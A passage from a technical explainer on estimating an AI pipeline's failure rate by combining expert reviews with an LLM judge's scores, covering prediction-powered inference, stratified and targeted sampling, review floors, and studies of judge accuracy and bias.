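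The tuned version makes the smaller adjustment. It starts from the experts' count and moves it by a fraction *λ* of the difference between the flag rate over all outputs and the flag rate in the sample:

estimate = 11% + *λ* × (14% − 16%).

With *λ* = 0 the team ignores the judge, and *λ* = 1 gives the plain correction. The best value is the covariance of the expert label and the judge score divided by the variance of the judge score, which here is 0.056/0.1204 = 0.465. If the judge only flags or passes outputs, this equals the failure rate among flagged outputs (50%) minus the rate among passed ones (3.5%). The estimate becomes 11% − 0.465 × 2% = 10.1%.

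With the best *λ*, the variance is

Var(*Y*) × (1 − *ρ*²)/*n*,

where *Y* is the expert's label (1 for wrong, 0 for right) and *ρ* is its correlation with the judge's score. (The design effect uses the same letter for an unrelated quantity.) In the example *ρ* is 0.54 and *ρ*² is 0.29, so the variance is 0.090 × 0.71/*n* = 0.064/*n*. The 400 reviews are now as informative as 563 without the judge, and the margin of error shrinks to ± 2.5 points. Alternatively, the team can keep its old margin of ± 2.9 points with 284 reviews.

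A judge that only flags or passes makes the calculation easy. The team takes the failure rate among reviewed flagged outputs and among reviewed passed ones, and weights them by the known shares of all letters:

0.14 × 32/64 + 0.86 × 12/336 = 0.070 + 0.031 = 10.1%.

Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. It gives the same result as the tuned correction when the team estimates *λ* from the same sample. Its 95% interval here runs from 7.7% to 12.5%.

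| Method | Estimate from this sample | Variance × *n* | Usual margin with 400 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting errors, no judge | 11.0% | 0.090 | ± 2.9 points |
| Sensitivity and false-positive rate | 7.9% | 0.221 | ± 4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 9.0% | 0.098 | ± 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 10.1% | 0.064 | ± 2.5 points |

Any of these methods could look best on a single sample by luck, so it is better to compare their variances. When the reviewed items are drawn at random from the current month, the tuned version should be the default.

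### Why agreement is the wrong measure

Teams usually choose a judge by how often it agrees with experts. The variance formula uses *ρ* instead, and a judge's agreement rate can differ widely from its *ρ*. In the table below, each judge scores the same 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong.

| Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Agreement | *ρ*² | 400 reviews are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
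| 0 | 0 | 90% | none | 400 |
| 100 | 100 | 90% | 0.04 | 415 |
| 700 | 700 | 90% | 0.29 | 563 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.44 | 720 |
| 200 | 0 | 92% | 0.18 | 490 |
| 950 | 1,450 | 85% | 0.31 | 577 |

Four of the judges agree with the experts equally often, but one adds nothing and another is worth 320 extra reviews. The judge with 85% agreement is more useful than the one with 92%. Agreement gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, but when errors are rare, missing one loses more information than raising a false alarm. A judge that flags too much still gives the team a small group that contains most of the errors.

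Even a judge with high agreement can have a large bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the failure rate estimated by a judge with agreement *r* can be off by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. With 90% agreement and a true failure rate of 10%, the judge could flag anywhere from 0% to 20% of cases. Two models would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points for such scores to rank them reliably, which is one reason a judge alone cannot pick the better version of a component.

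The correlation also explains the poor result of the sensitivity route. With random reviews, its variance formula simplifies to

Var(*Y*) × (1 − *ρ*²)/(*ρ*² × *n*),

which is the variance of the tuned correction divided by *ρ*². The sensitivity route beats the simple count only if *ρ*² is above one half, and it never beats the tuned correction.

### A ceiling of twice the reviews

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem shows that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction method can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores. The theorem covers right-or-wrong labels drawn at random, and a slightly weaker form holds for judges that give graded scores.

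Dorner and colleagues first prove that the correlation *ρ* between judge and expert determines the largest possible saving in labels. With unlimited judge scores, each expert label is worth at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) labels used without the judge, and the tuned correction reaches this limit. They then prove that *ρ*² can't exceed one half when the judge is worse at its task than the evaluated model is at its own.

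For a judge that flags or passes, a simple count makes the limit on *ρ*² plausible. The judge's disagreements with the experts are the errors it misses plus its false alarms. The component's failures are the errors the judge misses plus those it catches. If the judge disagrees with experts at least as often as the component fails, its false alarms must be at least as numerous as its catches, so at most half of its flags are correct. The best it can do is to catch every error at the price of as many false alarms. At a failure rate of 10%, that is the judge in the table with 1,000 flags of each kind, and *ρ*² is only 0.44. As failures become rarer, the value approaches one half but never reaches it. (This assumes that the judge flags wrong outputs more often than right ones.)

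The running example is exactly on the boundary, since the judge agrees with experts 90% of the time and the component is right 90% of the time. Its gain is a factor of 1.41, well short of two. Dorner and colleagues found similarly modest gains in experiments on MMLU, which uses multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, which uses open-ended questions. Savings above a factor of two were rare and appeared only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

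This is discouraging for a laboratory evaluating its newest model, because no better judge exists. An organisation that runs a small, cheap model on 10,000 letters a month can do better if it can afford a stronger model as the judge. If the judge flags 900 of the 1,000 wrong outputs and only 200 right ones, *ρ*² is 0.71, and 400 reviews give about the same precision as 1,370 without the judge. But the organisation could also use the stronger model for the component itself, and then the ceiling would apply again.

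### Fifty-six pairs of models

Choi and colleagues measured how often real judges are good enough for the sensitivity route. They had eight models answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Each model then judged whether the other seven models' answers were correct, given the question, the options and the chosen answer, which gives 56 pairs. Choi and colleagues repeated this with eight models on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which combines text and images. Because both benchmarks have answer keys, they could calculate the judges' true error rates, using 413,562 judgements on MMLU-Pro and 55,971 on MMMU-Pro.

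For each pair, Choi and colleagues calculated an efficiency ratio, the number of labels that direct random review needs divided by the number that the sensitivity route needs for the same precision. With the ideal mix of right and wrong outputs and unlimited judge scores, the ratio is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *f*)² / [*p*√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *p*)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]².

A ratio above 1 favours the judge. In the running example the ratio is 0.42, the inverse of the factor of 2.4 above. On MMLU-Pro, only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1, and on MMMU-Pro none did.

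The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model. This pair had a ratio of 1.45, and 89% of the judgements were correct. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, 84% of the judgements were correct, but the ratio was only 0.25. Many judges recognised correct answers well but accepted too many incorrect ones. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones.

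These ratios are optimistic in that they leave out the work of finding enough wrong outputs for the ideal mix. But they also compare human review with the weaker of the two corrections. The tuned correction can save some labels even when the ratio is below 1. For Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, a ratio of 0.25 implies a *ρ*² of at most 0.20, so the tuned correction could save up to a fifth of the labels. For the best pair, it could save up to 59%. The result of 6 in 56 is therefore strong evidence against the sensitivity route, but weaker evidence against judges in general.

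Judge scores also cost money. If one judge score costs *c*_J and one human label *c*_H, the sensitivity route is cheaper than direct review when

(√*A* + √(*D* × *c*_J/*c*_H))² < *p*(1 − *p*).

*A* is the squared bracket in the efficiency ratio divided by (*s* − *f*)², and measures the uncertainty from estimating the judge's error rates. *D* is *q*(1 − *q*)/(*s* − *f*)², and measures the uncertainty that more judge scores can remove. The comparison doesn't depend on the required precision. If *A* alone exceeds *p*(1 − *p*), as in the running example (0.213 against 0.090), using the judge doesn't save money at any price. For the six successful MMLU-Pro pairs, the judge became cheaper once a human label cost more than about $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 or $21.55. The thresholds are highest for pairs barely above break-even, where the judge saves so few labels that each one must be expensive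 to justify using it.

With the tuned correction, judging 10,000 outputs at one cent per score costs $100 and adds the equivalent of 163 reviews. This is cheaper than adding expert reviews if each one costs more than about 61 cents, which is likely unless the experts need only a few seconds per output. If the judge already runs for another purpose, such as catching errors before letters go out, using its scores adds no cost to the audit.

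### Tuning with few labels

The best *λ* depends on the judge's correlation with the experts, which the team has to estimate from the labels. When labels are scarce, estimating *λ* can itself add substantial uncertainty, according to Choi and colleagues' summary of Eyre and Madras (2025) and Mani and colleagues (2025). The formula Var(*Y*)(1 − *ρ*²)/*n* leaves out this uncertainty because it describes large samples.

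Suppose a team reviews only 20 outputs. On average, fewer than three of them are flagged. In 5% of samples none are, and the team then can't estimate *λ*. If three are flagged, there is a one-in-four chance that all three are wrong or all three are right. The team would then put the failure rate among flagged outputs at 100% or 0% instead of 50%, which moves the overall estimate by seven percentage points. With 20 reviews, the tuned correction reduces the variance by about 17%, compared with the 29% that the formula predicts. With 400 reviews, the shortfall is below one percentage point.

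A useless judge can make the estimate worse in small samples, because its weight should be zero and any error in estimating that weight adds noise. If expert and judge scores both follow a bell curve, tuning the weight helps only when *ρ*² is above 1/(*n* − 2). This means *ρ* has to exceed about 0.35 with 10 labels, but only about 0.05 with 400.

The simplest remedy is to fix *λ* before looking at the new labels, for instance at last month's value. The estimate is unbiased for any *λ* that doesn't depend on the current labels, and the exact value matters little. In the running example, any weight between 0 and 0.93 gives a better estimate than ignoring the judge, and 0.5 is nearly as good as the optimum of 0.465. The plain correction uses a weight of 1, just outside this range, so it does worse than ignoring the judge. Eyre and Madras instead use ridge regression, which estimates the weight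 but pulls it towards zero when there is little evidence for it.

### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

A team that knows something about its judge's accuracy can use that knowledge in the estimate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) set limits on the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. They then use maximum likelihood, which finds the failure rate and the permitted values of those two rates that make the observed data most probable. The data are the expert labels with their judge scores, and the judge's scores on all other outputs. Without the limits, this method gives the weighted average of the failure rates among flagged and passed outputs, so for a judge that only flags or passes, it does not improve on the tuned correction.

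The limits for each rate are the ends of a 75% Bayesian interval calculated from the expert labels. With a typical sample of 400 reviews, the interval would run from about 61% to 77% for the judge's sensitivity and from 6.4% to 9.7% for its false-positive rate. Fewer labels would give wider intervals.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of toxic comments and on replies that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of the tuned correction and similar methods. When they set separate limits for outputs according to the judge's confidence, the error was in some cases about 30% lower than with the best alternative. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

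In exchange, the estimate can be biased. If the limits exclude the judge's true rates, it stays wrong however many letters arrive. Shen and colleagues analyse this risk for the extreme case where the team fixes each rate at a single value. By their formulas, if the team in the running example knew both rates exactly, its margin of error would shrink to about ± 1 point. But if it sets the false-positive rate one point too low, the estimated failure rate rises by 1.3 points. The same mistake in the sensitivity moves the estimate by only 0.14 points, because wrong outputs are rare. A false-positive rate taken from last month's 360 correctly assigned letters has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a margin of ± 1 point would understate the team's uncertainty.

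The mathematical analysis covers only fixed rates. It doesn't cover the intervals that Shen and colleagues recommend, or using the same labels for both the limits and the estimate. A 9% gain is equivalent to adding about 40 reviews to 400. That seems too little to justify the added bias and complexity for a monthly failure rate, though it may be worthwhile when a team can get only a few dozen labels.

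### Labels from an earlier month

Despite its higher variance, the sensitivity route can be used even if the share of wrong outputs has changed since the review. It only requires the judge to flag wrong outputs, and right ones, at the same rates as before. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, requires the reviewed outputs to come from the same population as the outputs it describes.

Suppose the team reviews 400 letters in March and none in April. In April the failure rate doubles to 20%, but the judge still flags 70% of wrong outputs and 7.8% of right ones, so its flag rate rises to 20.2%. With March's labels, the plain prediction-powered correction gives 20.2% − 4% = 16.2%, and the tuned one gives 12.9%, because both assume the old relation between flags and errors still holds. The sensitivity route gives (0.202 − 0.078)/0.622 = 20%, the correct rate. Lee and colleagues found the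 same pattern in simulations that held true accuracy at 50% and varied the labelled outputs' accuracy between 25% and 75%. Of the five methods they compared, only the sensitivity route remained unbiased.

But the judge may be worse at recognising a new kind of error. If it passes all of the extra 1,000 errors, its sensitivity falls from 70% to 35%, but every correction based on March's labels, including the sensitivity route, still gives 10%. Only new reviews can reveal this fall. With 400 fresh random reviews, the failure rate measured among passed outputs would be 15% instead of 3.5%, and the tuned correction would give the right rate.

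Old labels are therefore useful for a provisional estimate between audits. The sensitivity route is the right way to make that estimate, as long as someone regularly checks a few new outputs.

### Judges that change with their prompt

A judge's error rates depend on its own instructions as well as on the outputs it judges. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judge answers to questions about videos after seeing four worked examples of accepted and rejected answers. They changed only the examples, then compared the judge with two human annotators on 200 answers from each of two datasets.

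When at least half of the examples were rejections, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human rate. When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset and 83% in the other, while people accepted 56.5% and 63.5%. The increase came from a single set of examples, which also contained a different mix of questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. However, tests with a single example showed an effect in the same direction, and whatever the exact size of the effect, a few lines in the judge's prompt can change its scores by more than any plausible change in the pipeline.

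Suppose the team adds examples to its judge's prompt and the flag rate falls from 14% to 7%, while the component still fails 10% of the time. If the team keeps the old correction of −4 points, it reports a failure rate of 3%. The sensitivity route with the old rates gives −1.2%, and the team can at least tell that something is wrong because a failure rate can't be negative.

The expert labels are still valid when the team switches to a new judge, because they describe the outputs, which haven't changed. The team can run the new judge on the full set and on the 400 reviewed letters, then recalculate the correction. Running it on the reviewed letters costs a few dollars. The same applies when the provider updates the model behind the judge, so it's worth storing the text of every reviewed output with its label.

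### Judges that favour some outputs

A judge may also score some kinds of output more leniently than others. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, had fifteen models compare pairs of answers made up of true and false statements, some of them padded with empty clauses. Several cheap models preferred the padded versions, but the most capable ones did not. In one test with pairs of equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate answer every time.

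More judge scores do not solve this problem. If a judge rates long answers higher, it may be biased, or long answers may really be better. Xu and colleagues prove that both explanations fit any set of comparisons equally well, and in their data, 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about which was true. An auditor can instead compare the judge with some trusted labels, or show it the same content in a short and a long form.

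When reviews are chosen at random, this kind of bias does not distort the overall failure rate, because the reviews contain each kind of output in the right proportion. It can distort the figures for single groups, however. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 letters are long and the judge often misses mistakes in them, while the totals are the same as before.

| | Long letters | Short letters |
|---|---|---|
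| Letters | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong outputs, of which flagged | 400, of which 160 | 600, of which 540 |
| Right outputs, of which flagged | 1,600, of which 40 | 7,400, of which 660 |
| True failure rate | 20% | 7.5% |
| Judge's flag rate | 10% | 15% |
| Plain correction, overall error applied to both groups | 6% | 11% |
| Sensitivity route, overall rates applied to both groups | 3.6% | 11.6% |

The component does much worse on long letters, but the judge flags fewer of them. Both corrections give the right total of 10% but put the groups in the wrong order. A manager who relied on either correction would send the experts to check the short letters.

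The team has to correct each group with labels from that group. Lee and colleagues suggest using separate sensitivities and false-positive rates for short and long responses, and the tuned correction likewise uses a separate *λ* for each. About 80 of the 400 random reviews are of long letters. Using the judge narrows their margin around the true rate of 20% from ± 8.8 points to ± 7.6. This is still imprecise, but enough to show that long letters fail more often than short ones, whose margin is ± 2.3 points.

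## Choosing which outputs to review

So far the team has drawn its 400 letters at random and used the judge only afterwards, to adjust the estimate. But the judge scores every letter before any expert reads one, so the team can also use its flags to choose which letters the experts read. Experts would call 3.5% of the passed letters wrong and 50% of the flagged ones, so their verdict is much harder to predict for a flagged letter. Reviewing more flagged letters and fewer passed ones therefore makes the estimated failure rate more precise, as long as the team corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the estimate.

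### Splitting the budget between two strata

A stratum is a group of outputs that the team samples separately. Here the 1,400 flagged outputs form one stratum, with 14% of all letters, and the 8,600 passed outputs form the other, with 86%. The team draws letters at random within each stratum and weights the two failure rates by these shares:

estimate = 0.14 × (failure rate among reviewed flagged outputs) + 0.86 × (failure rate among reviewed passed outputs).

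With *n*_F reviews of flagged outputs and *n*_P of passed ones, its variance is

0.14² × 0.50 × 0.50/*n*_F + 0.86² × 0.035 × 0.965/*n*_P = 0.0049/*n*_F + 0.0249/*n*_P.

The simplest split is proportional, with 14% of the reviews (56) going to flagged outputs and the other 344 to passed ones. This gives a margin of error of ± 2.5 points, compared with ± 2.9 for a random sample that doesn't use the judge.

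Tuned prediction-powered inference also gave ± 2.5 points, and for a judge that only flags or passes, it is practically the same as proportional stratification. Proportional strata ensure that the sample contains 56 flagged outputs, while the tuned correction adjusts the estimate when a random sample happens to contain 64. Doing both gains nothing, because the flag rate in a stratified sample already equals the overall flag rate, so there is nothing left to correct. Strata are safer in very small audits, because a random sample of 20 letters may contain no flagged output, while a proportional split always includes three.

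Neyman allocation goes further and minimises the variance. A stratum with share *W*, label standard deviation *S* and *n* reviews contributes *W*²*S*²/*n* to the variance, and one more review there reduces the variance by about *W*²*S*²/*n*². As long as this reduction is larger in one stratum than in the other, moving a review to that stratum lowers the total variance. At the best split the reductions are equal, so the number of reviews in each stratum is proportional to *W* × *S*.

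For right-or-wrong labels, *S* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.50 for flagged outputs and 0.183 for passed ones. Multiplying each group's share of outputs by its *S* gives 0.14 × 0.50 = 0.070 and 0.86 × 0.183 = 0.158, so flagged outputs get 400 × 0.070/0.228 = 123 reviews and passed outputs get 277. The margin shrinks to ± 2.2 points. The 400 reviews are now as precise as 694 random ones without a judge, up from 563 with the proportional split.

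| Reviews of flagged and passed outputs | Errors found | Plain average of the labels | Margin with correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, judge ignored (about 56 and 344) | 40 | 10% | ± 2.9 points |
| Proportional (56 and 344) | 40 | 10% | ± 2.5 points |
| Neyman (123 and 277) | 71 | 17.8% | ± 2.2 points |
| Equal (200 and 200) | 107 | 26.7% | ± 2.4 points |
| Mostly flagged (280 and 120) | 144 | 36% | ± 2.9 points |
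| Only flagged (400 and 0) | 200 | 50% | none |

Reviewing anywhere from about 80 to 180 flagged letters keeps the margin within a tenth of a point of the best one, so the exact split matters little in that range. Reviewing 280 flagged letters is no better than ignoring the judge, because too few reviews remain for the 86% of letters that the judge passed.

### Undoing the selection with weights

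The third column of the table shows the result of simply counting the errors among the 400 Neyman labels. On average, the experts find 61.5 errors among the 123 flagged outputs and 9.7 among the 277 passed ones. That is about 71 out of 400, or 17.8%, and the usual formula gives an interval of 14.0% to 21.5%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. This is selective-review bias, and it is easy to introduce by accident, for instance when an analyst exports the labels months later without knowing how the team chose which outputs to review.

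Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias by counting each reviewed output 1/(review probability) times. The review probability is the chance that an output goes to an expert, and it is fixed before anyone sees the label. It is 123/1,400 = 8.8% for a flagged output and 277/8,600 = 3.2% for a passed one, so each reviewed flagged output counts as 11.4 outputs and each reviewed passed one as 31.0. The 61.5 errors among reviewed flagged outputs then represent 700 errors, and the 9.7 among reviewed passed outputs represent 300. The total is 1,000 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 10%.

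Weighting also lets the team use labels it would otherwise discard. When it split its budget between 200 random letters and 200 more flagged ones, it estimated the failure rate from the random half alone, with a margin of ± 4.2 points. That half contains about 28 flagged and 172 passed letters, so the experts read about 228 flagged and 172 passed letters in total. Weighting all 400 labels reduces the margin to ± 2.5 points.

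To compute the weighted estimate, the team has to store the review probability with every label. Letters that reached an expert for some other reason, such as a citizen's complaint, have no known probability. The experts should still correct them, but the analyst has to leave them out of the estimate.

### Finding the right split without knowing the failure rates

Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates in the two strata, which the audit is meant to measure. Last month's rates are usually good enough, because the margin of error changes little with how reviews are split between the strata. A team without earlier labels can start with a pilot, such as the one Choi and colleagues describe, with ten reviewed outputs from each stratum.

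In the running example, a pilot of ten passed outputs has a 70% chance of containing no errors. An estimated failure rate of zero would make *S* zero for passed outputs and send all remaining reviews to flagged ones. Choi and colleagues avoid this by adding half an error and half a correct output to each pilot. No errors in ten then count as 0.5/11 = 4.5%, and five in ten as 5.5/11 = 50%. With these pilot results, the other 380 reviews split into 106 flagged and 274 passed outputs. Including the pilots, the totals are 116 and 284, close to the ideal 123 and 277.

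Pooling pilot and later labels in one average can bias the estimate, because the pilot's result determines how many more reviews each stratum gets. In Choi and colleagues' estimator, each of a stratum's ten pilot labels represents only its own output, and the later reviews represent the rest of the stratum. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but 20 of the 400 reviews contribute almost nothing to it. Setting the allocation from last month's rates instead of a pilot avoids that loss.

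Choi and colleagues tested three ways of dividing labels among a model's answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions. Without using a judge, they sorted the answers into five bands by GPT-5.5's own confidence in each answer, from 1 to 100, and merged neighbouring bands until each held at least 25 answers. They then simulated 5,000 audits with 200 labels each. The true accuracy was 80.5%. The typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every band received the same number of labels, 2.46 with proportional allocation, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true rates, which a real team would not know.

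A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points by the standard formula. Sorting by confidence and sampling in proportion therefore needed roughly a fifth fewer labels than random sampling for the same error, while 200 labels allocated equally were only as precise as about 73 random ones. GPT-5.5 reported high confidence most of the time, so equal allocation put many labels in small strata and left too few for the stratum that held most of the answers. An equal split does well in the running example because there are only two strata and the labels vary far more in the smaller one. A team that cannot estimate the failure rates in advance should choose proportional allocation, which is rarely worse than a random sample.

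These results do not require the model's confidence to be accurate, because the estimate uses confidence only to sort the answers into strata and takes each stratum's failure rate from the labels. On MMMU-Pro, the set of questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, and one reported confidence almost 60 points above its accuracy. If the confidence scores sort the answers poorly, the strata have similar failure rates and the team gains little.

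### A separate review probability for every output

Many judges give a graded score, for instance a 15% chance that an output is wrong, and two strata waste much of that detail. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give every output its own review probability. Let *f* be the judge's score for an output, *Y* the expert's label (1 for wrong, 0 for right) and *π* the review probability. *R* is 1 if an expert reviews the output and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is the average over all *N* outputs of

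*f* + (*Y* − *f*) × *R*/*π*.

Every output adds its score to the total. A reviewed output also adds the judge's error, multiplied by 1/*π* to account for similar outputs that nobody reviewed. With the probabilities from the Neyman split, a flagged output with a score of 0.5 adds 0.5 if it is not reviewed, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 11.4 = 6.2 if a reviewer finds it wrong.

The estimate is unbiased for any score. *R* equals 1 with probability *π*, so *R*/*π* is 1 on average, the two *f* terms cancel, and *Y* remains. If *π* is the same for every output, the formula becomes the plain prediction-powered correction.

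The variance comes from the chance involved in choosing the reviews. *R*/*π* has variance (1 − *π*)/*π*, or 1/*π* − 1, so as an estimate of this month's failure rate the average has variance

(1/*N*²) × the sum over all outputs of (*Y* − *f*)² × (1/*π* − 1).

Zrnic and Candès add Var(*Y*)/*N* because they treat the outputs as a sample from a larger population. In either version, an output adds a lot to the variance if the judge's score is far from the human label and the output has a small probability of being reviewed.

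The best review probabilities follow from the same reasoning as Neyman allocation. Let *e*² be the judge's average squared error on outputs similar to a given one. Slightly increasing that output's review probability *π* reduces the variance in proportion to *e*²/*π*². If this ratio differs between two outputs, the team can lower the variance by shifting some probability from one to the other, so at the optimum *e*/*π* is the same for every output. The review probability should therefore be proportional to *e*, the typical size of the judge's error, and scaled so that the probabilities add up to 400. For a judge that only flags or passes, with *f* set to each group's failure rate, *e* is the standard deviation within the group and the rule gives exactly the Neyman split.

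The choice of scores affects the margin. If the team enters a flag as *f* = 1 and a pass as *f* = 0, the best possible margin is ± 2.5 points. If it instead enters each group's failure rate, *f* = 0.5 for a flag and *f* = 0.035 for a pass, the best possible margin is ± 2.2 points.

A graded score can do even better. Suppose it splits the 8,600 passed outputs into 1,600 doubtful ones with 240 errors and 7,000 safe ones with 60 errors.

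| Group | Outputs | Failure rate | Review probability | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,400 | 50% | 10.4% | 146 |
| Doubtful | 1,600 | 15% | 7.5% | 119 |
| Safe | 7,000 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 135 |

The margin falls to ± 1.9 points. This figure is somewhat optimistic, because the ± 1.96 rule is unreliable with so few errors. The experts find only about one error a month among the 135 safe outputs, and in nearly a third of months they find none.

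The workload also varies if software decides independently for each letter whether to send it to an expert. The team gets 400 reviews a month on average, but may get 360 one month and 440 the next. Drawing a fixed number of letters from each stratum avoids this.

### Why every output needs some chance of review

Under the optimal rule, the team does not review outputs on which the judge makes no errors. In practice, the team can only estimate those errors. If it sets the review probability for a group of outputs to zero, no expert checks the judge's verdicts on that group, and the estimate for the group depends entirely on them.

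A very small probability is almost as bad. If the team reviews 0.1% of passed outputs at random, the experts see about nine of them a month, and each error they find counts as 1,000 letters. In three months out of four, they find none of the 300 errors the judge missed, and the estimate is about 7%. In the other months, it jumps to 17% or more. The average over many months is correct, but no single month's estimate is useful. The 7% estimates are more dangerous because all the errors found come from a large sample of flagged outputs, which makes the calculated interval narrow.

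A review floor, the smallest review probability that any output receives, prevents this by limiting the weight of any single label. With a floor of 2%, no reviewed letter counts for more than 50 letters, so one unexpected error moves the estimate by at most half a percentage point. The earlier design with 200 random and 200 flagged letters has this floor because the random half alone gives every letter a 2% chance of review.

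Zrnic and Candès create a floor by mixing the targeted probability with the uniform one, *n*/*N*, which is 4% in the example:

mixed probability = (1 − *τ*) × targeted probability + *τ* × *n*/*N*.

Any *τ* above zero guarantees each output a chance of at least *τ* × *n*/*N* of being reviewed. If the team has earlier labels, it can choose the *τ* that would have given the smallest variance on them. Zrnic and Candès use 0.5 as the default when labels arrive one after another.

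Mixing in uniform sampling matters because their uncertainty score for right-or-wrong labels is not optimal. It makes the probability of reviewing an output proportional to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* is the predicted chance that the output is wrong. The optimum for a well-calibrated score is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which falls much more slowly as *p* approaches zero. In the running example, the simpler score sends 280 reviews to flagged outputs and 120 to passed ones (the "mostly flagged" row in the first table). The resulting margin of ± 2.9 points is no better than ignoring the judge. An equal mix with uniform sampling sends 168 reviews to flagged outputs and 232 to passed ones, which gives a margin of ± 2.3 points, close to the best possible.

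The floor also helps the audit detect new errors that the judge misses when the pipeline changes. If 1,000 more letters go to the wrong category and the judge passes them all, the number of errors in a sample of 277 passed outputs rises from about 10 to 42.

### What the reported savings compare

Zrnic and Candès report that their method can save over 80% of the labels compared with random sampling that doesn't use predictions. Most of that saving comes from the predictions, and a smaller part comes from choosing which outputs to label. They separate the two effects by also comparing their method with one that combines the same predictions with randomly chosen labels.

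They used three datasets in which every label was already known, hid the labels, and repeated each audit 1,000 times. In the first, a model used people's backgrounds to predict whether they approved of Joe Biden's or Donald Trump's political messaging after the 2020 US election. The second was Californian census data, which they used to study the relationship between age and income. They used the third to test whether a certain chemical modification is more common in proteins with loosely structured regions, with predictions from AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The table shows how many fewer labels the method needed to produce intervals of the same width.

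| Quantity | Saving against random labels without predictions | Saving against random labels with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Protein structure | over 75% | 20–25% |

The last column shows the percentage of labels saved by choosing which outputs to label instead of sampling at random. A saving of 25% means that 400 targeted labels give as precise an estimate as 533 random ones. The savings are similar in the running example, where the Neyman split saves 42% compared with counting errors in a random sample and 19% compared with the tuned correction. The census saving is much larger, probably because a prediction of income can be wrong by a few dollars or by hundreds of thousands, so finding the large errors helps more than it would with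 right-or-wrong labels, where no single error can be that large.

A saving of 80% is a factor of five. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge can at most halve the number of reviews needed, but their theorem applies only when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The election survey measures people's answers instead of evaluating a model, and predictions can correlate closely with those answers. For Biden's approval, the two savings together imply that using predictions with randomly chosen labels already reduced the number of labels by about 80% (0.15/0.75 = 0.20).

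The theorem also assumes that the labels come from a random sample, so it does not limit targeted reviews. For example, when the team counts only flags and passes, the graded judge above agrees with the experts on 90% of outputs, exactly as often as the component is right. Its scores make 400 labels worth about 590 with random reviews, well below the ceiling of 800, but about 980 with targeted reviews. The higher figure depends on knowing which outputs are safe, and a team that misjudges this can lose more than it gains.

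### When targeting does worse than random sampling

The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the judge's uncertainty scores are bad, but it can still be imprecise. If many errors are in outputs the judge rates as safe, few of those errors enter the sample and each one gets a large weight.

The "mostly flagged" split can lose much of its precision when the judge misses errors. Suppose the judge misses 1,000 new errors, so that the failure rate rises to 20% and the rate among passed outputs to 15%. With 280 flagged and 120 passed reviews, the margin is ± 5.6 points. Drawing 400 letters at random would give ± 3.9, so the 400 targeted reviews are only as precise as 198 random ones. The Neyman split loses far less precision, with a margin of ± 3.8 points, because it still reviews 277 passed outputs.

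Zrnic and Candès saw the same problem when they trained their election model on only ten people. Judging by the savings they report, using this model's uncertainty to choose whom to label took about a sixth more labels than random selection for Biden's approval. When they retrained the model after every 100 new answers, the method needed about 30% fewer labels than random selection for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump. Retraining like this is legitimate as long as the score and review probability for each output depend only on labels collected earlier.

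Retraining takes labels that a small audit may not have. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, instead decide how far to trust the scores. They define a path from the targeted probabilities at *ρ* = 0 to uniform ones at *ρ* = 1, with the same expected number of reviews at every point. The path can be the linear mixture described above. They recommend a geometric one, in which the review probability is proportional to

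(targeted probability)^(1 − *ρ*) × (uniform probability)^*ρ*.

Halfway along this path, each output's probability is proportional to the square root of its targeted probability, because the uniform probability is the same for every output. In the running example, this changes the poor split of 280 and 120 to about 152 and 248, with a margin of ± 2.3 points.

To choose *ρ*, the team first estimates the judge's squared error on each output, using earlier labels or a first batch of reviews. It then calculates the variance at many points along the path and picks the *ρ* with the smallest variance. For the linear path, some targeting helps if the judge's squared errors are larger, on average, where the review probability is higher. Otherwise, random sampling is best.

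This step fails if the team derives both the review probabilities and the estimated errors from the same scores. Li and colleagues prove that full targeting then always looks best, however bad the scores are. They instead assume that the estimated errors may be wrong by up to a certain total amount, and choose the *ρ* with the smallest worst-case variance. A larger allowance moves the choice towards uniform sampling. They set the allowance by cross-validation, trying several values on part of the labels and checking them on the rest.

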